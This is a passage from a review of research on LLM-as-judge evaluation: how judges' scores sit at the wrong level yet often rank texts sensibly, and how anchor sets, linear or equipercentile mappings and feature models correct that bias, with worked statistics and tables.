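For single texts, the judges' scores on the same summaries were at the wrong level but sensibly ordered. The median expert gave 86% of the 1,600 summaries the top mark for fluency. Gemma 3 matched the experts' fluency score on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, and when they differed from the experts, they nearly always scored lower. A program that always printed 5 would have matched the experts far better than either judge did, which is why both judges had negative alphas for fluency.

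The order was much better than that. Haldar and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau-b, which looks at every pair of summaries:

τ_b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / √(pairs the experts separate × pairs the judge separates)

The value for fluency was 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5. The values for the other three criteria were between 0.38 and 0.44, so fluency looks like the weakest criterion even by this measure.

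That comparison understates the judges' performance. The experts gave so many summaries a 5 that about three-quarters of all pairs were tied. The judges' scores were unrounded, so they can have had few ties. A judge that ordered all the remaining pairs as the experts did would therefore score about 0.25 / √(0.25 × 1), or 0.5, rather than 1. Gemma 3 reached half of that and Qwen 3.5 three-fifths. By this rough calculation, Gemma 3 put about 75% of those pairs in the experts' order, and Qwen 3.5 about 80%. A judge can get nearly every fluency score wrong and still usually identify the less fluent of two summaries.

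Computing the unrounded score requires the probabilities the model assigns to the marks 1 to 5, and many users never see them. Whole-number scores produce ties, and a tie loses the correct order, as a reversal does. The judges that Yu and colleagues tested lost the order this way whenever they gave an irrelevant passage the same label as a moderately relevant one.

The right order also depends on whose ratings are used as the standard. Here it means the experts' order, which Narayanan's largest judge matched fairly well, although its ranking of these summaries was almost unrelated to the crowdworkers'.

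*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) uses a language model to tidy up code that a decompiler has recovered from compiled programs. One person and an LLM judge each scored the raw and tidied versions of 20 programs. Both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of the 20 pairs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times larger in the judge's scores, almost entirely because the two scored the raw code so differently. As far as one rater can show, the judge ranked the code correctly, but its scores were not a reliable measure of how much the tidying improved it.

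Tiwari's two small judges scored GPT-2's answers too generously and also failed to keep the human order. Their rank correlations with the human scores were only 0.26 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. Noisy human ratings can't explain this, since the nine annotators agreed almost perfectly. The two judges agreed with each other (0.48) more than either agreed with people, so checking one against the other would have given a user false reassurance.

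### Stories that people could not rank

The most striking conflict over order comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering write better short stories. For each of 20 story ideas, the researchers paired a story by a reasoning model with one by a non-reasoning model from the same company. They did this for three pairings of models, which gave 60 pairs of stories. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair without knowing which model had written which story, and chose the better one.

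The LLM judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average as the judge's choice. The judge combined Llama and Qwen configurations. For each dimension, the researchers used the configuration that had best matched human ratings on an older set of 97 stories. On that older set, the judge's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.644.

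| Comparison | Human votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it | Judge's average score advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% | +0.52 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% | +0.21 |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% | +0.41 |

The judge reversed the readers' order for the DeepSeek models, choosing R1 in 19 of 20 pairs while readers leaned towards V3. The judge and the readers agreed on overall preference in only 30% of the DeepSeek pairs.

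The gap between 98.3% and 55.2% looks worse than it is, because the judge's figure counts pairs and the readers' figure counts individual votes. If the reasoning model's story were slightly better every time, a judge sensitive to small differences would choose it in every pair, while readers with different tastes would still split their votes. The human result is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for all three comparisons include 50% and the readers agreed with one another barely more than chance (an alpha of 0.07). So the study doesn't prove that V3 writes better stories than R1. It does show that the judge was far more one-sided than the readers, since its rate was above the human interval in all three comparisons.

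The order condition explains this. When people rate two systems almost equally, any consistent difference in the judge's offsets determines the ranking. An advantage of 0.21 points is only 5% of the range and would hardly matter between a good story and a bad one, but here it was enough to win 19 of 20 pairs.

The cause of the extra inflation is less clear. Across the 120 stories, shorter sentences went with higher scores from the judge, most strongly for engagement (a correlation of −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But readers also tended to give a reasoning model more votes the shorter its sentences were relative to its rival's (−0.59). Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek result, because R1 and V3 wrote sentences of nearly the same length. R1's stories were about 95 words longer, but the judge tended to give longer stories lower scores.

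The results also rule out predictability as an explanation, at least in the form that Wataoka and colleagues proposed. In all 60 pairs, the reasoning model's story was less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the judge. The judge might have responded to polish or openly stated emotion, neither of which the researchers measured.

The check on the older stories had not revealed this problem. That set mixed human stories with work by models from 2023, many of them weak, so quality varied widely and a judge needed only a rough sense of it to achieve a good correlation. The new stories all came from strong models. A high correlation on varied texts is therefore poor evidence that a judge can rank texts that are nearly equal.

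### When a ranking is safe to use

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a study of text ranking by Brocai and Becker, who found that disagreements are concentrated on pairs with small gaps in quality and so do limited damage to the overall ranking. This is reassuring for someone sorting essays of mixed quality, but less so for a developer, who typically wants to compare a new version of a system with the last one, or the two best systems on a leaderboard, where small gaps are normal.

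In several studies, LLM judges have not ranked models in the same order as humans. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the judge's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, but the p-value was 0.28, so this could easily be chance. Judging from these two numbers, the study compared only about five models, and with so few, only a perfect match would be statistically significant. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared judges with human panels on marketing ideas and typically found rank correlations of 0.35 or less. Changing the judge often reordered the models, and the researchers advise against using LLM judges to rank models on such tasks.

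The texts should also share a style, a length and a type of author, because their offsets are then more likely to be equal. Comparisons of human essays with machine essays don't meet this condition, and neither do comparisons that include the judge's own work. In the merchant-risk study by Wang and colleagues, Grok 4's offset for its own text was about 0.45 points higher than its average offset for the other four models' texts. The experts had rated Grok's text only 0.15 points below Gemini's, so a difference of that size could easily put Grok's text ahead.

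Using several judges is a limited safeguard against a wrong ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* reports that different judges tend to disagree with people on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single one. It also cites an analysis of chatbot answers in which the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when all twelve judges chose the same answer. Some of those human votes were surely careless or a matter of taste, but even a unanimous panel of judges doesn't prove that people would choose the same winner.

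Finally, the same judge has to score every text, because a constant offset cancels only when it applies to both sides of a comparison. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats a model's drop in the ranking as a measurement failure if it happens because a strict judge has replaced a lenient one. This can happen on any leaderboard that keeps old scores when it updates its judge. After a change like the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in Sunkavalli's audit, texts scored by the old judge would keep an advantage over texts scored by the new one, even if each judge perfectly ranked the texts it scored.

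## How well the bias can be corrected

If a judge's scores are known to be too high by a certain amount, subtracting that amount works well for the average score of a large batch of texts but does much less to correct the score of any single text.

### Subtracting the offset

The procedure starts with an anchor set, a random sample of *n* texts from the batch. People and the judge score the anchors with the same rubric, and the average difference between them estimates the offset. The user then subtracts it from the judge's average on all the other texts:

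Corrected average = J̄ − (1/n) Σ (Jᵢ − Hᵢ)

where J̄ is the judge's average on the other texts and the sum runs over the anchors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for yes-or-no verdicts, under the name prediction-powered inference. It proves that the result is correct on average however biased the judge is, provided that the anchors and the other texts come from the same population.

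An offset estimated from a small anchor set can still be far from the true one. If the differences between judge and human scores on individual texts have a standard deviation of *s*, the estimate from *n* texts has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. If *s* were 0.8 (an invented figure), the standard error would be 0.8/√*n*, compared with a true offset of, for example, +0.24 on a 1–5 scale, which is what GPT-5.1 showed on the VAE explanations.

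| Anchors | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | ±0.50 |
| 30 | 0.15 | ±0.29 |
| 43 | 0.12 | ±0.24 |
| 88 | 0.09 | ±0.17 |
| 400 | 0.04 | ±0.08 |

With 43 anchors, an estimated offset of +0.24 would be just large enough to distinguish from zero at the 95% level. But estimates vary from sample to sample, and if the true offset is +0.24, about half of samples would give a lower estimate that can't be distinguished from zero. Detecting an offset of that size 80% of the time takes about 88 anchors, from ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.8 / 0.24)².

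Subtraction starts to help earlier than that, because it replaces an error of 0.24 with a random error of about 0.8/√n, which is smaller once there are more than about 11 anchors. But extra anchors do not reduce the margin of at least ±0.15 that comes from having only nine raters.

The average human score on the anchors is already an unbiased estimate for the whole batch, so the judge can help only by making that estimate more precise. For yes-or-no verdicts, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that this help is limited when the judge's error rates have to be estimated from the same human labels. Even unlimited judge verdicts then reduce the estimate's variance by at most a fraction r², the squared correlation between judge and human. A linear correction of ordinary scores has the same limit. The twelve judges in Sunkavalli's audit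 had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 on the Portuguese essays, so even with unlimited judge scores, 100 human-graded essays would give an estimate about as precise as 128 to 146 human-graded essays alone.

Shen and colleagues restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate less variable. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler corrections, and by about 30% when they also grouped texts by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

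### What subtraction did for essay scores

After the pre-registered analyses, Sunkavalli tested several corrections on the Portuguese essays. In each of 200 random splits, he estimated the corrections from the anchors and applied them to 400 other essays. The table gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over the judges. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large errors.

| Correction | Anchors | Typical error (points out of 1000) |
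|---|---|---|
| None | | 191 |
| Subtract the offset | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the offset | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear mapping | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors achieved most of the improvement, and going from 30 to 100 gained two points. The reason is that squared error has two parts:

(typical error)² = offset² + s²

Subtracting the offset leaves *s*, the judge's disagreement with people about particular essays, plus a little error from estimating the offset. The combined error is s√(1 + 1/n). With *s* at 159 points, this gives 167, 162 and 160 for the three anchor sets, matching the table. Adding anchors reduces only the error in estimating the offset, so even a thousand would not bring the total below 159.

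Removing each judge's offset also changes which judge looks best. Uncorrected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points, the largest of the twelve judges, compared with 183 for Llama 3.3 70B. With the offsets removed, Sonnet's error would fall to about 153, the lowest of all, while Llama's would stay at about 181, the highest. If the scores will be corrected, it therefore makes sense to choose a judge by its remaining disagreement with human ratings, regardless of the size of its offset.

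Some of that disagreement is random error in the human marks, which would be about 99 points if their reliability is 0.7.

The remaining error is serious for individual students. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600. Before correction, Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Subtracting the offset with 100 anchors reduced the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%, so it still misclassified 26% of the essays. He concludes that, even after correction, none of the twelve judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions on its own.

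Averaging repeated scorings doesn't help much either, because it reduces random variation but not bias. Scores for the same essay varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 43 points. By a rough calculation, scoring each essay once instead of three times would have raised the typical error from 191 points to 194, and averaging infinitely many runs would have lowered it to 189.

### Stretching the scores as well as shifting them

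One offset cannot fix compressed scores. A linear mapping can, at least in part, because it estimates a slope as well as a shift:

Corrected score = a + b × J

On the essays, this gained only six points over subtraction, a difference that Sunkavalli says the test could not distinguish from chance. The mapping that minimises error also pulls every score towards the average when the judge's scores correlate only weakly with human ones. With a correlation of about 0.5, the corrected scores would vary only about half as much as the human ones.

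Equipercentile mapping avoids this by giving the judge's top tenth of scores the values of the human top tenth, and so on down the scale. Sunkavalli attributes its poor result to overfitting, but more anchors would probably not have fixed this, because stretching the judge's scores to the human spread also stretches their errors. When two sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, their typical difference is σ√(2(1 − r)), where *r* is their correlation. With σ at 180 points and *r* at 0.515, that is about 177, close to the 178 he measured.

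*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) separates three aims: getting the average right, getting each score right, and reproducing the spread of human scores. Giving every text the human average would achieve the first perfectly but be useless for the other two. Morandi tested two corrections on a simulated judge that scored 0.71 points too high on a 1–5 scale, using GPT-4's scores in place of human ratings. With 100 anchors (texts with known reference scores), both corrections brought the average within 0.08 points of the reference. A small neural network predicted individual scores better than a linear mapping only with many more anchors (an average error of 0.320 against 0.359 with 1,500). This comparison favours the network because Morandi built a curve into the judge's bias that no straight line can fit.

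Matching the spread of scores is useful for putting several judges on one scale. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had four open models score 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated the conversations themselves. They measured how far a judge's scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of human ratings. With 32 carefully chosen anchors, shifting the scores reduced that distance from 0.69 to 0.58, and matching both the average and the standard deviation reduced it to 0.48.

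The corrections did not make the judges better at telling good conversations from bad ones, because a linear mapping with a positive slope leaves the order unchanged. The best rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.32 both before and after correction. Züfle and colleagues then applied the same corrections to calls in which people booked or changed flights, mostly with AI agents. The judges' score distributions moved much closer to one another, but this doesn't show that they moved closer to human ratings. Most judges matched people's preferences between those calls no better than always picking the shorter call would.

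With few human-rated items, fitting a mapping from judge scores to human scores is riskier than subtracting a fixed amount, because there is more to estimate. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found linear rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 such items, and got better results by showing them to the judge as examples. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a correction moved many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for summary completeness from 5 to 4, and the judge's rank agreement with people fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

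### Modelling the gap with features of the text

If judges over-reward particular features, a correction could take those features into account. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, does this with a model called Bridge. It assumes that each text has a hidden score, Z_H, for how much people like it. The probability that a person gives rating *k* or lower is

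P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(Z_H − a_k))

where a_k is the cutoff between rating *k* and the next one up. The judge has its own cutoffs, which absorb any general leniency, and its own hidden score:

Z_J = β Z_H + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a measured feature of the text, such as its length. β measures how strongly the judge responds to what people value, and each γ measures how much a feature changes the judge's score when the human score stays the same.

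To fit the model, the researchers get the probability that the judge gives each rating, either directly from its output probabilities or by sampling 50 answers. They convert these probabilities into Z_J, solve the equation for Z_H, and choose the values for the cutoffs, β and the γs that make the human ratings most likely.

The Bridge paper tested the method with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,780 BigGen Bench answers that humans had rated on a five-level scale and 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels and no text features, the corrected judgments beat the raw ones on both datasets. They matched the human rating more often and gave more realistic probabilities, though the paper reports these gains only in plots. A plain logistic regression did about as well on Chatbot Arena but worse on BigGen Bench. Giving GPT-4o-mini up to 80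 of the labelled answers as examples helped only slightly, which conflicts with the result in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*.

The table gives the range of γ across the six judges for the main features, each measured in standard deviations. A negative value means people reward the feature more than the judge does.

| Feature | Dataset | Range of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Length | BigGen Bench | −0.83 to −0.39 |
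| Length | Chatbot Arena | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | Chatbot Arena | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Positive sentiment | BigGen Bench | −0.31 to −0.12 |
| Writing quality | BigGen Bench | −0.38 to −0.02 |
| Bold text | Chatbot Arena | +0.25 to +0.77 |

A judge can give longer answers higher scores and still get a negative γ for length if people favor length even more, so the negative values don't contradict other studies in which judges preferred padded answers. The result for bold type fits the evidence that judges over-reward visible formatting. The result for writing quality goes against the usual explanation of optimism bias, since three of the six judges rewarded it significantly less than people did and none rewarded it more. These are associations in existing data, so they don't prove that changing a feature would change the gap.

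Adding the features improved the predicted probabilities on both datasets, but simple recalibration without them produced most of the total gain. Someone with a few dozen human labels probably needs only the simple recalibration.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

For accept-or-reject judges, a correction can use the two error rates instead of the average surplus. Let *g* be the true share of valid texts, A the share of valid texts that the judge accepts, and R the share of invalid ones that it rejects. The judge accepts a share

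P = gA + (1 − g)(1 − R)

and solving for *g* gives

g = (P + R − 1) / (A + R − 1)

The judge from the code-feedback example, which accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, accepts 85.5% overall when half the feedback is invalid. A user who had measured its surplus on mostly good feedback would subtract 1.9 points and report 83.6%. The formula gives (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, which is the correct 50%. But dividing by 0.21 also multiplies any error in P by nearly five, so correcting a judge that distinguishes valid from invalid feedback this poorly requires very accurate estimates of its rates.

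Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all fourteen judges and all fourteen models at once, using 196 observed acceptance rates to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for each model and two rates for each judge. A penalty kept the solution close to the human labels where these existed. The table compares the largest errors in the estimated share of valid feedback.

| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
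|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 |

Much of the majority vote's error came from missing or badly formatted verdicts, and repairing most of them reduced the error to 4.8 points. The four-vote veto did well partly because its mistakes cancelled out. It caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback and rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. These two errors nearly balanced because so few items were invalid, so they would not balance on material with more invalid feedback.

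The 1.2-point error is less impressive than it looks beside the other figures. Jain and colleagues had human labels for six models. With five in the calibration set, only one was left for testing, so the "largest" error was that model's error, averaged over the six ways of leaving one out. The errors for single judges and votes, by contrast, are the worst across all six models. The models were also very similar, and four had validity rates between 92.8% and 93.5%. Using the average of the other five as the estimate, without any judge, would have given an error of about 2.3 points on the same measure. The regression halves that error but requires roughly 40 hours of expert labelling per model. It also assumes that each judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the feedback.

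### Choosing a better scale

Changing the prompt or the scale might prevent some of the bias, leaving less to correct. In the comparison of five judges, prompts that discouraged a preference for markdown had mixed success. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the scale in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models each scored 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, with fractions allowed. The researchers measured agreement as the intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average, which falls if one group scores consistently higher.

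| Scale | Agreement | Average gap (share of range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale was best overall, but the 0–10 scale was best for open-ended chatbot answers (0.570 against 0.517) and the 0–100 scale for rating how similar two sentences are. The differences are small, and the students may account for part of them. Agreement with the six men fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement with the six women fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale, so one or two erratic raters could have caused much of the drop. The average gap doesn't distinguish scores above the human ratings from scores below them, so the study doesn't show that any scale makes judges less lenient.

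Scores on different scales are not interchangeable. Even after Li and colleagues converted scores for open-ended chatbot answers to the same range, a model's own scores on the three scales had an average agreement of only 0.74. An offset measured on a 1–5 scale may therefore be wrong for a 1–10 scale, even after doubling.

### When a correction expires

Morandi says any correction of this kind requires that the anchors come from the same mix of texts as the scores to be corrected, and that neither the judge nor the human raters change in the meantime.

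A new version of the judge breaks the second condition. To correct the 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, Sunkavalli estimated a separate offset for each version from 100 essays. This removed the drop on average, and 95% of the corrected results were within 13 points of zero. The method needs no new human grading if the user has kept the old anchor essays and their marks.

Detecting such a change takes even less work. Having both versions score the same 20 essays revealed four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

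A correction measured on one kind of text can increase the error on another. Llama 3.3 70B's scores were too high by 3% of the range for Portuguese texts and too low by 19% for English texts, so subtracting the Portuguese offset from the English scores would have increased the error to 22%. A correction may also do harm when the rubric is new or when a batch has many more weak texts than the anchor set had.

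A correction also holds only for the kind of people who scored the anchors. Subtracting 0.24 points from GPT-5.1's scores for the VAE explanations would bring their average down to that of the mixed panel of nine, but it would still be 0.25 points above the experts' average and would fall 0.16 points below the beginners'.

Comparisons between texts of similar style and length need no correction, even over time, if the same version of the judge scores all of them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that judge scores may replace human ones when the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined. For safety assessments and mental health, it keeps expert ratings as the standard.
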